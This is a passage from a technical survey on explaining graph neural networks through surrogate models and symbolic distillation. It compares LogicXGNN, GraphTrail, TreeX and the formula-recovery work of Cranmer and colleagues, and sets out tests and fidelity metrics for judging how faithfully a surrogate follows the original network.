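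Geng and colleagues report in their introduction that GraphTrail reaches 66 percent fidelity on its concepts for Mutagenicity, but that none of its explanation subgraphs is chemically valid. In their tables, however, GraphTrail averages 73.9 percent fidelity on its concepts and 65.9 percent on the subgraphs over three runs, and 61.9 percent of the subgraphs are valid. The introduction may describe a single run and give the subgraph fidelity as the concept fidelity.

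The problem is clearer on BBBP, where GraphTrail scored 97.2 percent on its concepts but 50.0 percent on its subgraphs, none of which was valid. GraphTrail writes a formula for only one class and assigns the remaining graphs to the other. Since the subgraphs don't occur in any molecule, the formula assigns every molecule to the same class, which explains the 50 percent score.

Geng and colleagues traced the invalid subgraphs to a bug. GraphTrail's code merges two versions of each tree, one with atom types and one with node numbers. The merge is correct only if both versions list the nodes in the same order, which they don't always do. A mismatch can put a hydrogen atom in a ring, which is chemically impossible. A comment in the code already notes this error. Fixing the bug should make the subgraphs valid, but different neighbourhoods would still share trees.

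### How LogicXGNN builds its rules

LogicXGNN, the method that Geng and colleagues propose instead, takes its concepts from neighbourhoods in the training graphs:

1. Compute a hash, a short code, for the shape of each node's receptive field, ignoring the features. Nodes with identically shaped surroundings get the same hash.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's class from its vector for the whole graph, which is the average of the node vectors. Note which few entries of the vector the tree uses, and their thresholds.
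3. Apply these thresholds to every node vector, writing 1 for an entry at or above its threshold and 0 for an entry below it. The hash and these bits together form a predicate, which holds for a graph if at least one node matches it.
4. Fit another decision tree that predicts the network's class from the predicates. Its paths are the rules.
5. If several predicates share a hash but have different bits, fit a tree that tells them apart by the input features of the neighbourhood. This gives the grounding rules.

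Geng and colleagues illustrate this with five small graphs in two classes. Each node has a degree and a type, A or B. A one-layer network computes two numbers per node and classifies all five graphs correctly. The tree in the second step uses only one of these numbers, with a threshold of 0.18. The third step produces six predicates.

Predicates p₁ and p₂ both describe a node with one neighbour and differ only in their bit. According to the grounding tree, the node has type A in p₁ and type B in p₂. Predicate p₃ describes a node with two neighbours and a bit of 1. The tree in the fourth step uses only p₃, and no other predicate describes a node with two neighbours. The final rule therefore assigns a graph to class 1 if at least one node has two neighbours, and to class 0 otherwise.

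This last translation makes the rule broader than the predicate. In the five graphs, every node with two neighbours was at or above the threshold of 0.18. A new graph could have such a node below the threshold. Then p₃ would be false, but the rule in words would still be true.

The predicates also record only whether a pattern occurs, but the network averages over all nodes, so its output can depend on how common the pattern is. Armgaan and colleagues list the same limitation for GraphTrail and GLGExplainer. None of the three methods could directly express the 12-node rule for AIDS.

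Another possible source of error is that LogicXGNN learns its rules only from training graphs that the network classified correctly. The network's class matches the true label on these graphs, so the rules are not trained to imitate its mistakes, but they still reproduce many of them. On NCI1, the GCN is wrong on 29 percent of test molecules, the rules are wrong on 36 percent, and the two disagree on 26 percent. Both are therefore wrong on about 20 percent of the molecules, which is roughly two thirds of the network's mistakes.

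### Results by dataset

The table compares fidelity on the concepts with data-grounded fidelity, in percent. IMDB contains networks of actors who appeared together in films.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, data-grounded | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, data-grounded | LogicXGNN, data-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | no rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
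| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

LogicXGNN leads GraphTrail by 21 points on average, but about 70 percent of this lead comes from BBBP and IMDB. On BAMultiShapes, the difference is under three points.

Validity is the share of explanation subgraphs that are real fragments of molecules in the dataset. LogicXGNN necessarily scores 100 percent on both datasets tested because it copies its subgraphs from training graphs. GLGExplainer also scores 100 percent on Mutagenicity, but its data-grounded fidelity there is only 39.0 percent, so a real subgraph can still poorly illustrate the concept in the formula.

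Coverage is the share of a class for which the rules still give the right answer after Geng and colleagues remove all invalid subgraphs. On Mutagenicity, LogicXGNN covers 80.1 percent of the mutagenic class and 82.6 percent of the other, while GraphTrail covers 0 percent of the mutagenic class and 78.5 percent of the other. On BBBP, LogicXGNN covers 98.2 percent of one class but 47.9 percent of the other, an average of 73.0 percent.

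That average is hard to reconcile with LogicXGNN's data-grounded fidelity of 85.3 percent on BBBP. None of LogicXGNN's subgraphs are invalid, so if the classes are weighted equally, its coverage and fidelity should be about equal, as they are on Mutagenicity. GraphTrail's 50.0 percent is consistent with equal weighting, but the 85.3 percent looks more like plain agreement, without class weighting. Even at 73.0 percent, LogicXGNN would score far higher than GraphTrail.

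Geng and colleagues describe LogicXGNN as 10 to 100 times faster than existing methods. This holds for GraphTrail, which took 5.6 hours on Mutagenicity, compared with about ten minutes for LogicXGNN. But GLGExplainer took only about twelve minutes, and LogicXGNN was just 1.2 to 2.6 times faster than it on the three molecular datasets. On three larger datasets, both other methods exceeded a 12-hour limit. LogicXGNN finished within four hours, with a fidelity of 87.4 percent on Reddit threads, 65.0 percent on GitHub networks and 59.7 percent on Twitch networks. However, the separate runs listed for Twitch average only 56.8 percent, which is not much better than guessing between two classes.

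### A metric and a method from the same authors

Geng and colleagues designed both the metric and the method that scores best on it, and some of their choices favour LogicXGNN. Other methods get credit only when a graph contains an exact copy of the illustrated subgraph, while LogicXGNN's predicates can also hold through the grounding rules, which cover neighbourhoods it doesn't illustrate. The table also gives LogicXGNN's best result across several tree depths. Because its rules come from a decision tree, they can't contradict each other, so it is never penalised for ambiguous predictions.

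Some of this is legitimate, since the grounding rules are part of what the reader gets. The earlier test by Armgaan and colleagues, who had no stake in LogicXGNN, also supports the main criticism. They found that GLGExplainer did worse on its illustrated subgraphs. The size of the drop is less certain, because on Mutagenicity it was 9 points in their test and 23 in the test by Geng and colleagues.

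High fidelity can also mean that there was little to explain. On BAMultiShapes, LogicXGNN scored 100 percent fidelity for two architectures whose accuracy was 47.5 percent. These networks probably assign every graph to the same class, which a single rule can reproduce.

The predicates may be hard for readers to understand. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, point out that one LogicXGNN predicate for Mutagenicity covers both nitro and amine groups, because their atoms are arranged in the same shape. A chemist would separate the two, but if the network treats them alike, a predicate that covers both describes the network correctly.

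### TreeX keeps most of the network

A network that classifies whole graphs has message-passing layers, which compute the node vectors, a readout, which merges these into one vector for the graph, and a classifier, which turns that vector into a raw score for each class. TreeX, the method of Lu and colleagues, keeps the layers and the classifier unchanged and replaces only the readout. It works as follows:

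1. Sort the node vectors of each training graph into at most three clusters, and average each cluster. Then sort these averages, across all graphs, into between 6 and 30 concepts. Each concept has a central vector and a typical subgraph for display.
2. Learn rules for each class. A rule joins several clauses with "and", and each clause offers up to two alternatives, such as "concept 2 is present or concept 5 is absent".
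3. Give each rule a vector by combining the vectors of its concepts, with a minus sign for concepts that must be absent.
4. Learn a weight for each rule so that the classifier's scores come close to the original ones.

The new scores are

φ(Σᵣ wᵣ zᵣ eᵣ)

where φ is the original classifier, wᵣ the weight of rule r, zᵣ a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the rule applies to the graph, and eᵣ the rule's vector. Training minimises the squared difference from the original scores.

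This makes it possible to measure what each rule contributes. BA-Neg, a synthetic dataset by Lu and colleagues, has four classes of graphs: those with a house, a ring, both or neither. One TreeX rule requires the house concept to be present and the ring concept to be absent. When it applies, it raises the score for "house only" by 3.09 on average and lowers the score for "ring only" by 3.12. But these figures describe the rule's effect in TreeX. Whether it has the same effect in the original network can't be checked by removing it, because that network contains no such rule.

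TreeX reproduces the network's probabilities closely on simple data but only roughly on molecules. On three two-class datasets, its probabilities were off by an average of 0.03 for BA-2motifs, 0.21 for Mutagenicity and 0.25 for NCI1. The next table shows how often TreeX and LogicXGNN predicted the network's class and how long they took.

| Dataset | TreeX agreement | LogicXGNN agreement | TreeX time | LogicXGNN time |
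|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 89.0% | 82.7% | 10 s | 20 s |
| Mutagenicity | 80.4% | 81.4% | 30 s | 610 s |
| NCI1 | 74.2% | 73.8% | 30 s | 440 s |

Lu and colleagues copied the LogicXGNN figures from the paper by Geng and colleagues, who used different hardware and explained GCNs, whereas the TreeX figures are for GINs. On BAMultiShapes, the GIN classified every test graph correctly, while the GCN was only 80.5 percent accurate and may have been harder to describe with rules. The table therefore can't show whether TreeX or LogicXGNN is better.

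Lu and colleagues also treat their agreement figures as equivalent to data-grounded fidelity, but TreeX recognises concepts in a new graph by their node vectors and doesn't search for the displayed subgraph. Its agreement is therefore measured on concepts, like that of GLGExplainer and GraphTrail. TreeX partly compensates by marking which nodes and edges of each new graph activated a concept, so the reader sees pieces of that graph.

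### What a surrogate gains and loses by keeping parts of the original

Keeping the layers prevents one kind of error. In the earlier example of papers and datasets, the original network ignored feature p, but a surrogate could match its predictions by using p alone. A surrogate that works from the network's node vectors can't do this if the layers have discarded p. If two signals both remain in the vectors, though, it could still choose the wrong one.

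In return, the rules explain less of the network. They don't show why the layers place a certain group of atoms in a certain concept, and the reader has to run those layers to apply a rule to a new molecule. LogicXGNN also needs the node vectors to build its rules, but afterwards anyone can apply the grounded rules to a graph without the network.

The readout was also already the simplest part of the network. In the GINs that Lu and colleagues explained, it is just the average of the node vectors. Suppose a graph has ten nodes, and TreeX sorts them into clusters of six, three and one. Multiplying the cluster averages by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and adding them up gives exactly the original graph vector, so the clustering itself adds no error to the readout.

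The loss comes from the next steps, when TreeX replaces each cluster's average with the central vector of a concept and records little more than whether that concept is present. A nitro group then counts the same in a molecule of 10 atoms as in one of 100, although the original average gives its atoms ten times as much weight in the smaller molecule.

The classifier may also behave differently because, as with masked graphs, its new inputs are unlike those it was trained on. It was trained on averages of node vectors, but TreeX gives it weighted sums of rule vectors, some of which contain subtracted concepts. TreeX's rule weights can compensate for this on the training graphs, but the errors of 0.21 and 0.25 on molecules show that keeping the original classifier doesn't guarantee the original scores.

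## Can a graph neural network be distilled into an equation?

Trees and rules suit networks that choose between classes. Many graph networks in science instead predict numbers, such as a particle's acceleration, and scientists often prefer an equation for these. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) use symbolic regression to replace each learned function inside a graph network with a formula.

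### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for both the form of an equation and its constants, whereas ordinary regression only fits the constants in a fixed form. A program generates random formulas from variables, constants and operators, keeps those that fit the data well, changes and recombines them, and repeats this many times. Longer formulas can nearly always fit better, so the program returns the best formula at each length, and the user decides how much error to accept for a shorter one.

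Cranmer and colleagues measure length, or complexity, by counting the operators, constants and variables in a formula. They choose the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity:

score = −Δ log(error) / Δ complexity

The table shows some of their candidates for a network trained on particles that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between two particles. Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical displacements between them, and m₂ is the mass of the particle that exerts the force. The scores are calculated from the published errors.

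| Complexity | Formula | Mean error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx / r² | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx / r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx) / r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx) / r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The selected formula has complexity 16. It has the right form, because a force of size 1/r along the line between two particles has the components Δx/r² and Δy/r².

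### Why the network makes the search feasible

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables, and each particle's acceleration depends on all the other particles. When Cranmer and colleagues ran the search on a simulation of six particles without a network, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted poorly.

Message passing divides the problem into two smaller functions. The message function computes the message between two particles, and the node function turns the sum of a particle's messages into its acceleration. If finding either function took a search through a billion formulas, finding both at once from the accelerations alone would mean trying every pair, or 10¹⁸ combinations. With a trained network, one can record each function's inputs and outputs and search for each formula separately, which would take only two billion trials. The message function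 takes only two particles as input, however many the system contains.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train a graph network in a way that keeps its messages few-dimensional.
2. Record the inputs and outputs of each internal function and fit a formula to them.
3. Put the formulas in place of the functions.
4. Fit the constants again, this time to the original data, because the errors of the separate fits accumulate.

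Unlike DnX, this procedure needs access to the inside of the network, and the first step requires control over its training.

### Which force laws the method recovered

Cranmer and colleagues simulated systems of four or eight particles in two or three dimensions and trained four kinds of network to predict the particles' accelerations. The standard network used 100 numbers per message. The bottleneck network used one number per dimension of the space. The L1 network used 100 numbers with a penalty on their size, which pushed most of them to zero. The KL network drew each number from a bell curve, with a penalty that pushed unneeded numbers towards noise.

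They then tried to recover four force laws (charges, 1/r, 1/r² and springs), each in two and three dimensions. The last two columns are for springs in two dimensions. R² measures how well a weighted sum of the true force components predicts the messages, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training | Force laws recovered | Prediction error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 of 8 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| Bottleneck | 8 of 8 | 0.046 | 1.000 |
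| L1 | 6 of 8 | 0.045 | 1.000 |
| KL | 4 of 8 | 1.7 | 0.883 |

The standard network predicted the springs about as well as the bottleneck network, but its messages looked nothing like forces. Good predictions therefore don't show that a network contains a readable law. The L1 network's two failures, both on charged particles, also support this conclusion. In three dimensions, it had the lowest prediction error of the four networks but an R² of 0.002.

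The method is therefore poorly suited to explaining an ordinary network that is already trained. Like GraphChef, it works best on a network that researchers have prepared for it.

The outcome can also vary with the search program and the training run. For springs in three dimensions, one program fitted the KL network's message with 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which is wrong because it ignores the spring's resting length. The table counts this case as a success because Cranmer and colleagues used a different program, PySR, for the tally. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) repeated the experiments in two dimensions and fitted two message components for each of the four forces. The standard network yielded the correct form for four of the eight components, although three of those four lacked one of the two directions. The KL network failed on 1/r and succeeded on 1/r², the reverse of the 2020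 result.

Tan and colleagues also tried pruning, which starts with 100 numbers per message and removes the least variable ones during training. It recovered the correct form for all eight components, with small flaws in two. They present it as a way around needing to know the number of dimensions in advance, but the pruning still has to stop at the right number.

### Why a recovered formula need not be the physical law

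Even with a perfect network, the messages match the forces only up to a linear transformation. Let f₁ and f₂ be the forces that two neighbours exert on a particle, e₁ and e₂ the corresponding messages, and φ the node function. Ignoring mass, a network that is right for any number of neighbours must satisfy

φ(e₁) = f₁, φ(e₂) = f₂ and φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂

It follows that φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂), so φ is linear. If a message has as many numbers as a force, φ can be inverted, and each message is a linear transformation of the force. Training doesn't determine which transformation, because multiplying every message by an invertible matrix changes no prediction if the node function reverses the multiplication.

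The L1 network for springs in two dimensions is an example. Its main message component was approximately

(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r)

The true force has the components 2Δx(1 − 1/r) and 2Δy(1 − 1/r), so the message is 0.30 times the horizontal force plus 0.68 times the vertical one. A reader who knows the spring law will recognise it, but one looking for an unknown law might conclude that the force acts more strongly in one direction, even though the coefficients 0.60 and 1.36 arose by chance during training.

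The transformation can also depend on the particle that receives the message. Gravity is proportional to both masses, but the formulas that Cranmer and colleagues print for their 1/r and 1/r² forces contain only m₂. Tan and colleagues found the same and say this may be because the message function learned accelerations, which are forces divided by the receiver's mass m₁. The network's predictions are the same whether it divides by m₁ before or after adding up the messages. If every training example has four particles, the network can also add a constant to each message and subtract three times that constant in the node function. This probably accounts for some of the stray constants in the recovered formulas.

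Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, designed a network to remove most of this freedom and trained it on 30 years of solar-system data for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). The network had to make the messages between each pair of bodies equal and opposite, and to divide each body's summed messages by a single learned number that served as its mass. Symbolic regression on the messages then produced Newton's law of gravitation, and refitting the masses with this formula brought them close to the true values. The messages can be read as forces because Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into the network, so the experiment recovered the law of gravitation by assuming the other two.

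Without such structure, a network can predict orbits well even if it has learned no general law. Tan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Vafa and colleagues in which transformers trained on planetary motion made accurate predictions, but symbolic regression on those predictions gave different force laws for different samples.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer: predicting the density around a clump of dark matter, called a halo, from the masses, positions and velocities of nearby halos. The target is the overdensity δ, the amount by which the local density exceeds the average, divided by the average. They took 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe and linked those within about 150 million light years of each other.

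They trained an L1 network with 100 numbers per message. Only one of the 100 varied noticeably, so a single formula could describe the messages. Combined with a formula for the node function, it gave

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Here Mᵢ is the mass of halo i, rᵢⱼ is the distance between halos i and j, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. The formula's mean error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

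The two formulas are more alike than they look. The hand-designed one adds up the mass within a fixed radius. In the new one, the fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's weight is nearly constant up to a certain distance and then drops almost to zero. The new formula therefore also approximately sums the mass within a radius, but its radius is fitted to the data and it uses the halo's own mass differently.

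To test the formula on unfamiliar data, Cranmer and colleagues removed the 20 percent of halos with an overdensity above 1, trained a new network on the rest and distilled it. The new formula had the same form as the original. They fitted its constants to the remaining 80 percent and compared it with the network.

| Model | Mean error on the training halos | Mean error on the removed halos |
|---|---|---|
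| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on the training halos and much more accurate on the denser ones. One likely reason is that a ReLU network continues in straight lines outside its training data, while the formula keeps its curved shape.

### A better theory and a worse description

This is a good result for cosmology, where the network is only a tool for studying the halos, but the same numbers are evidence against the formula as an explanation of the network. The distillation error, meaning the mean distance between the formula's predictions and the network's, is at least the difference between their mean errors. That difference is 0.0811 − 0.0634, or 0.018, on the training halos and 0.142 − 0.0892, or 0.053, on the denser ones. The actual distillation errors could be much larger, but Cranmer and colleagues don't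 report them.

Like the short rule for the AIDS molecules, the formula can't explain the mistakes it corrects, which here are the network's larger errors on dense halos. The last step of the procedure adds to the problem, because fitting the constants to the original data moves the formula towards the truth, even where the network was wrong. The form of the equation still comes from the network, and two networks trained on different halos led to the same form, which is some evidence that both had learned something like it. Someone who wants to describe the network could keep the form but fit the constants to the network's predictions, then measure how much the formula still differs from the network on both dense and ordinary halos.

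### When the formula predicts worse

Other work has found formulas that outperform their networks. Lemos and colleagues report that their gravitation formula predicted orbits far more accurately than the network. Tan and colleagues distilled an ordinary neural network, trained on one trajectory of the Lorenz system (a standard example of chaos), into formulas. On a later part of the same trajectory, the formulas had nearly twice the network's squared error (15.65 against 8.18), but they did substantially better than the network across 200 new trajectories.

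These systems obey short equations. Similarly, in *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025), symbolic regression exactly recovered a standard numerical scheme from a graph network trained on the heat equation. Formulas tend to lose accuracy where no short equation is known. In *From GNNs to Symbolic Surrogates via Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Delay Prediction*, Marouani, Singh and colleagues (2025) distilled a graph network that predicts delays in communication networks. Replacing its parts with formulas one at a time reduced 20,094 trained parameters to 267 constants, but raised the squared error on test data from 40.8 to 54.9. The error rose most sharply when they replaced the final layers.

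More accuracy is lost when the formula has to be short enough to read. In *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) first search for a suitable graph network, then fit formulas to its internal functions and prune the result. Their hardest task was to predict how strongly molecules bind to metal surfaces, with 1,679 examples. The network's cross-validation error was 0.19 electronvolts. The table gives the formulas' errors over all the data, including the training examples.

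| Model | Error (electronvolts) |
|---|---|
| Distilled model with 801 coefficients | 0.21 |
| Distilled formula with 30 terms | 0.47 |
| Distilled formula with 2 terms | 0.66 |
| Direct symbolic regression with 7 terms | 0.57 |
| Direct symbolic regression with 4 terms | 0.69 |

The model with 801 coefficients is nearly as accurate as the network, but it is too long for anyone to understand as an equation. The two-term formula has three times that model's error and is barely more accurate than a four-term formula found without a network, so it must leave out most of what made the network accurate. On the two easier tasks, the electronic properties of a crystal and the solubility of small molecules, distillation was not substantially more accurate than direct symbolic regression.

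Yao and colleagues also fit the coefficients to the measured or simulated property rather than to the network's predictions. When they shorten the formula, they choose its terms by accuracy on validation data. They can optionally add a criterion that measures agreement with the longer distilled formula, but not with the original network.

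## How can one measure what a surrogate has lost?

Accuracy figures like those for the distilled formulas don't show how closely a surrogate follows the original network. For that, one has to compare the two models directly. Five tests cover most of what can go wrong, starting with the cheapest:

1. Measure how often the models agree on inputs that distillation didn't use, separately for each class and for nodes with few and many neighbours.
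2. Measure agreement again on masked inputs.
3. Give the original network the surrogate's explanations and measure how much its output changes.
4. Repeat the third test with randomly chosen nodes and with a ranking that ignores the network.
5. Train a second original network that works differently, distil it too, and check that the explanations change.

Suppose a network classifies the accounts on a trading site as trustworthy or untrustworthy, and a surrogate gives the same label as the network to 900 of 1,000 accounts. The numbers in this example are invented.

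### Agreement on unseen nodes

The surrogate must not have been trained on the network's predictions for these 1,000 accounts. Otherwise, agreement would only show how well the surrogate fits its training data, as in the figures from Pereira and colleagues. The breakdown by degree matters because a GCN weights neighbours by how many there are, so a surrogate may imitate it well for sparsely connected nodes and badly for the rest.

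| Class predicted by the network | Neighbours | Accounts | Surrogate agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | up to 10 | 700 | 693 (99%) |
| Trustworthy | more than 10 | 150 | 137 (91%) |
| Untrustworthy | up to 10 | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Untrustworthy | more than 10 | 50 | 10 (20%) |

A surrogate that called every account trustworthy would agree with the network on 850 of the 1,000 accounts, so 90 percent agreement is only five points above that baseline. The untrustworthy accounts most need explaining, but the surrogate and the network agree on only 70 of those 150.

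On the 100 disagreements, the surrogate explains a class that the network didn't predict. If the network flags an account and the surrogate doesn't, the surrogate's explanation gives reasons to trust the account. A linear surrogate can also list the evidence for "untrustworthy", but its evidence for "trustworthy" outweighs it, so the list can't explain the network's decision. Explaining the network's decisions on these 100 accounts requires a method that works on the original network, such as GNNExplainer.

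### Agreement on masked inputs

The surrogate and the original network can match on complete graphs but differ on masked ones, which is the gap in the faithfulness bound for DnX. One can test for this by keeping the features of the nodes in each explanation, setting all other nodes' features to zero, and comparing the two models' outputs. The test should also include random masks, because the explainer's masks are fitted to the surrogate.

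Suppose the surrogate's predictions all stay the same after masking, but the network's prediction changes for 120 of the 900 accounts on which the two models had agreed. For these 120 accounts, the explanation is enough to produce the surrogate's prediction but not the network's, a difference the first test can't detect.

### Applying the explanation to the original network

The third test measures how much the masking lowers the probability of the class that the network originally predicted. Checking only whether the predicted class changes is too coarse, since a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 leaves a two-class prediction unchanged. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) similarly argues that class-based fidelity saturates easily, and compares the full class probabilities instead.

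| Accounts | Number | Average fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree on full and masked graphs | 780 | 0.02 |
| Models agree on full graphs only | 120 | 0.45 |
| Models disagree on full graphs | 100 | 0.50 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.12 |

An average fall of 0.12 looks acceptable, but it combines 780 accounts with almost no change and 220 where the explanation fails.

Fidelity-minus can hide even more because it compares accuracies. Suppose the network was right about 50 of the 100 accounts on which the models disagree, and it switches class on all 100 when given only the explanations. It then gets the first 50 wrong and the other 50 right. Its accuracy on these accounts is unchanged, so fidelity-minus is zero even though all 100 predictions have changed. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) uses a version that takes the absolute change for each graph before averaging, which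 prevents this cancellation.

Someone who needs explanations for all 1,000 accounts could keep the surrogate's for the 780 and run GNNExplainer on the other 220. If it runs as fast as it did on Cora, about one second per node, this would take less than four minutes, compared with 17 for all 1,000. It would be safer to use GNNExplainer for all 50 well-connected untrustworthy accounts, because at 20 percent agreement even the matches may be accidental. The new explanations should also go through the third test, since GNNExplainer can fail.

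### Comparison with random choice and the propagation weights

A fall of 0.12 means little without a comparison. Suppose the average fall is 0.31 for randomly chosen nodes, with as many per account as the surrogate's explanation contains, and 0.13 for the top nodes by propagation weight. The surrogate then does much better than chance but hardly better than a ranking that is the same for every network. This outcome is quite possible, since the propagation weights beat FastDnX on all six planted-motif graphs.

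The surrogate may have learned something even if the two rankings nearly tie. The network may rely most on close neighbours, in which case both rankings are right for most accounts. The informative accounts are those where the rankings select different nodes. If the surrogate's selection preserves the network's output better on those accounts, distillation has captured something that the links alone don't show.

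### A second network with different reasons

A good score on the first four tests could come from the data rather than the network, so the last test changes the network and keeps the data. For example, one can train a second network that reads only an account's own features, so that the correct explanation of each prediction is the account itself. If the surrogate of this second network gives high scores to neighbours, its explanations are wrong, no matter how often its predicted classes match the network's.

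An SGC will probably fail this test. Its propagation weights are fixed, so it can ignore a neighbour only if that neighbour's features contribute nothing. If the explanations for the two networks share, say, 4.5 of their five nodes on average, they mostly describe the graph rather than the networks.

In the earlier example of papers and datasets, one network used only feature p and another used only feature q, but both gave the same output at every node. Distilling each network from these outputs, with the same starting values, produces the same surrogate and therefore the same explanation, which must be wrong for at least one network. Adding masked graphs to the distillation data would distinguish the networks, because erasing q changes the output of only one.

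### Why fidelity scores can mislead

The third test has a weakness of its own, because it gives the original network graphs with most of their content missing. The usual measures for graph classification are

Fid₊ = average of P(G) − P(G − S)

Fid₋ = average of P(G) − P(S)

where G is the graph, S the explanation, and P the probability that the network gives to the class in question. A good explanation should have a high Fid₊ and a Fid₋ near zero. But on such incomplete graphs, a change in the output may reflect the unfamiliar input instead of the missing evidence.

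Amara and colleagues show that the result can mislead. They gave a trained GIN only the fragments that make molecules toxic. It classified the fragments as non-toxic, and its internal vectors for them lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules. On most of their datasets, the known explanations reached a faithfulness of only about 0.5 out of 1. On BA-2motifs, random edge scores had the highest faithfulness. On MNISTbin, a set of graphs made from images of digits, the highest was for the known explanation inverted, so that the irrelevant edges ranked first.

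### Robust fidelity

Zheng and colleagues reduce the problem by deleting only a small random part of the graph at a time. Let E_α(S) be a random selection from S that includes each edge with probability α. Robust fidelity is

Robust Fid₊ = average of P(G) − P(G − E_α₁(S))

Robust Fid₋ = average of P(G) − P(S + E_α₂(G − S))

The averages also run over repeated random draws (50 in the experiments). Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the ordinary measures. Setting α₁ to 0 and α₂ to 1 deletes nothing, so every explanation scores zero. Zheng and colleagues chose α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9. For a graph with 30 edges and a six-edge explanation, ordinary Fid₋ deletes all 24 other edges, while the robust version deletes 2.4 of them on average.

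To test the measures, Zheng and colleagues damaged the known motifs step by step, removing some motif edges and adding others, and checked whether the scores got worse as the damage increased. The table gives the rank correlation between score and damage for a GCN. The ideal is −1 for Fid₊ and 1 for Fid₋.

| Dataset | Fid₊ | Robust Fid₊ | Fid₋ | Robust Fid₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
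| Tree-Grids | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |

The improvement is large, but it is again measured against the planted motif, which the network may not use. For a GIN on Tree-Grids, the robust measures ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards, as the ordinary ones did. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN generalised poorly there. They also point out that an explanation containing the whole graph gets a perfect Fid₋, so the scores are only comparable between explanations of similar size.

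Robust fidelity also measures only sensitivity to small losses, not whether the explanation alone is enough for the prediction. If a network can recognise a house from either its triangle or its square, losing one edge may barely change the prediction, and a correct explanation then gets a low Fid₊. With six edges, 53 percent of the draws delete none (0.9⁶ = 0.53), which also keeps the scores small. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* reports a robust Fid₊ on MUTAG of 0.042 for PGExplainer without STORE and 0.060 with it. The paper doesn't specify whether the original network or the surrogate made the predictions behind these scores, and only the original's would count for the third test.

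*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by largely the same group, addresses two remaining faults. Some networks are unreliable even after small deletions, and a tenth of a large explanation can still be a lot to delete. The method fine-tunes a copy of the network on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β of each input, and never deletes more than that share during evaluation.

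In one experiment on images, the researchers added more and more noise to good explanations and deleted the pixels ranked most important first. The ideal correlation between noise level and score was −1. It was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity, 0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. The experiments covered images, time series and text, but not graphs. The fine-tuned copy is also itself a surrogate, so a good score applies to the original network only if the copy still behaves like it.

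### GInX-Eval

Amara and colleagues go further and retrain the network at every stage. GInX-Eval deletes the top-ranked share t of the explanatory edges from all training and test graphs, fine-tunes the network on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs:

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after deleting the top share t

A high value means that the network can't recover the deleted information from what remains. A second score, EdgeRank, checks whether the most informative edges come first:

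EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) × (GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)), for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

If removing the first 10 percent of the edges lowers accuracy by 0.3 and removing more doesn't change it, EdgeRank is 0.3. If accuracy instead falls by the same amount between 50 and 60 percent removal, EdgeRank is 0.15.

On a synthetic dataset of houses and grids, fine-tuning removed the distortion it targeted. When edges were deleted in order from least to most relevant, accuracy stayed the same until the relevant edges were gone, whereas without fine-tuning, deleting the least relevant edges already lowered it.

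Among real explainers, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer did no better than random edge scores, while GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer did about as well as the known explanations. But on every dataset except Benzene, deleting edges at random hurt accuracy about as much as deleting the known explanation. Amara and colleagues attribute this to strong correlations between informative edges, so that losing a few is enough to lower accuracy. When random scores do nearly as well as the known explanation, the test can reveal bad explainers but can hardly identify good ones.

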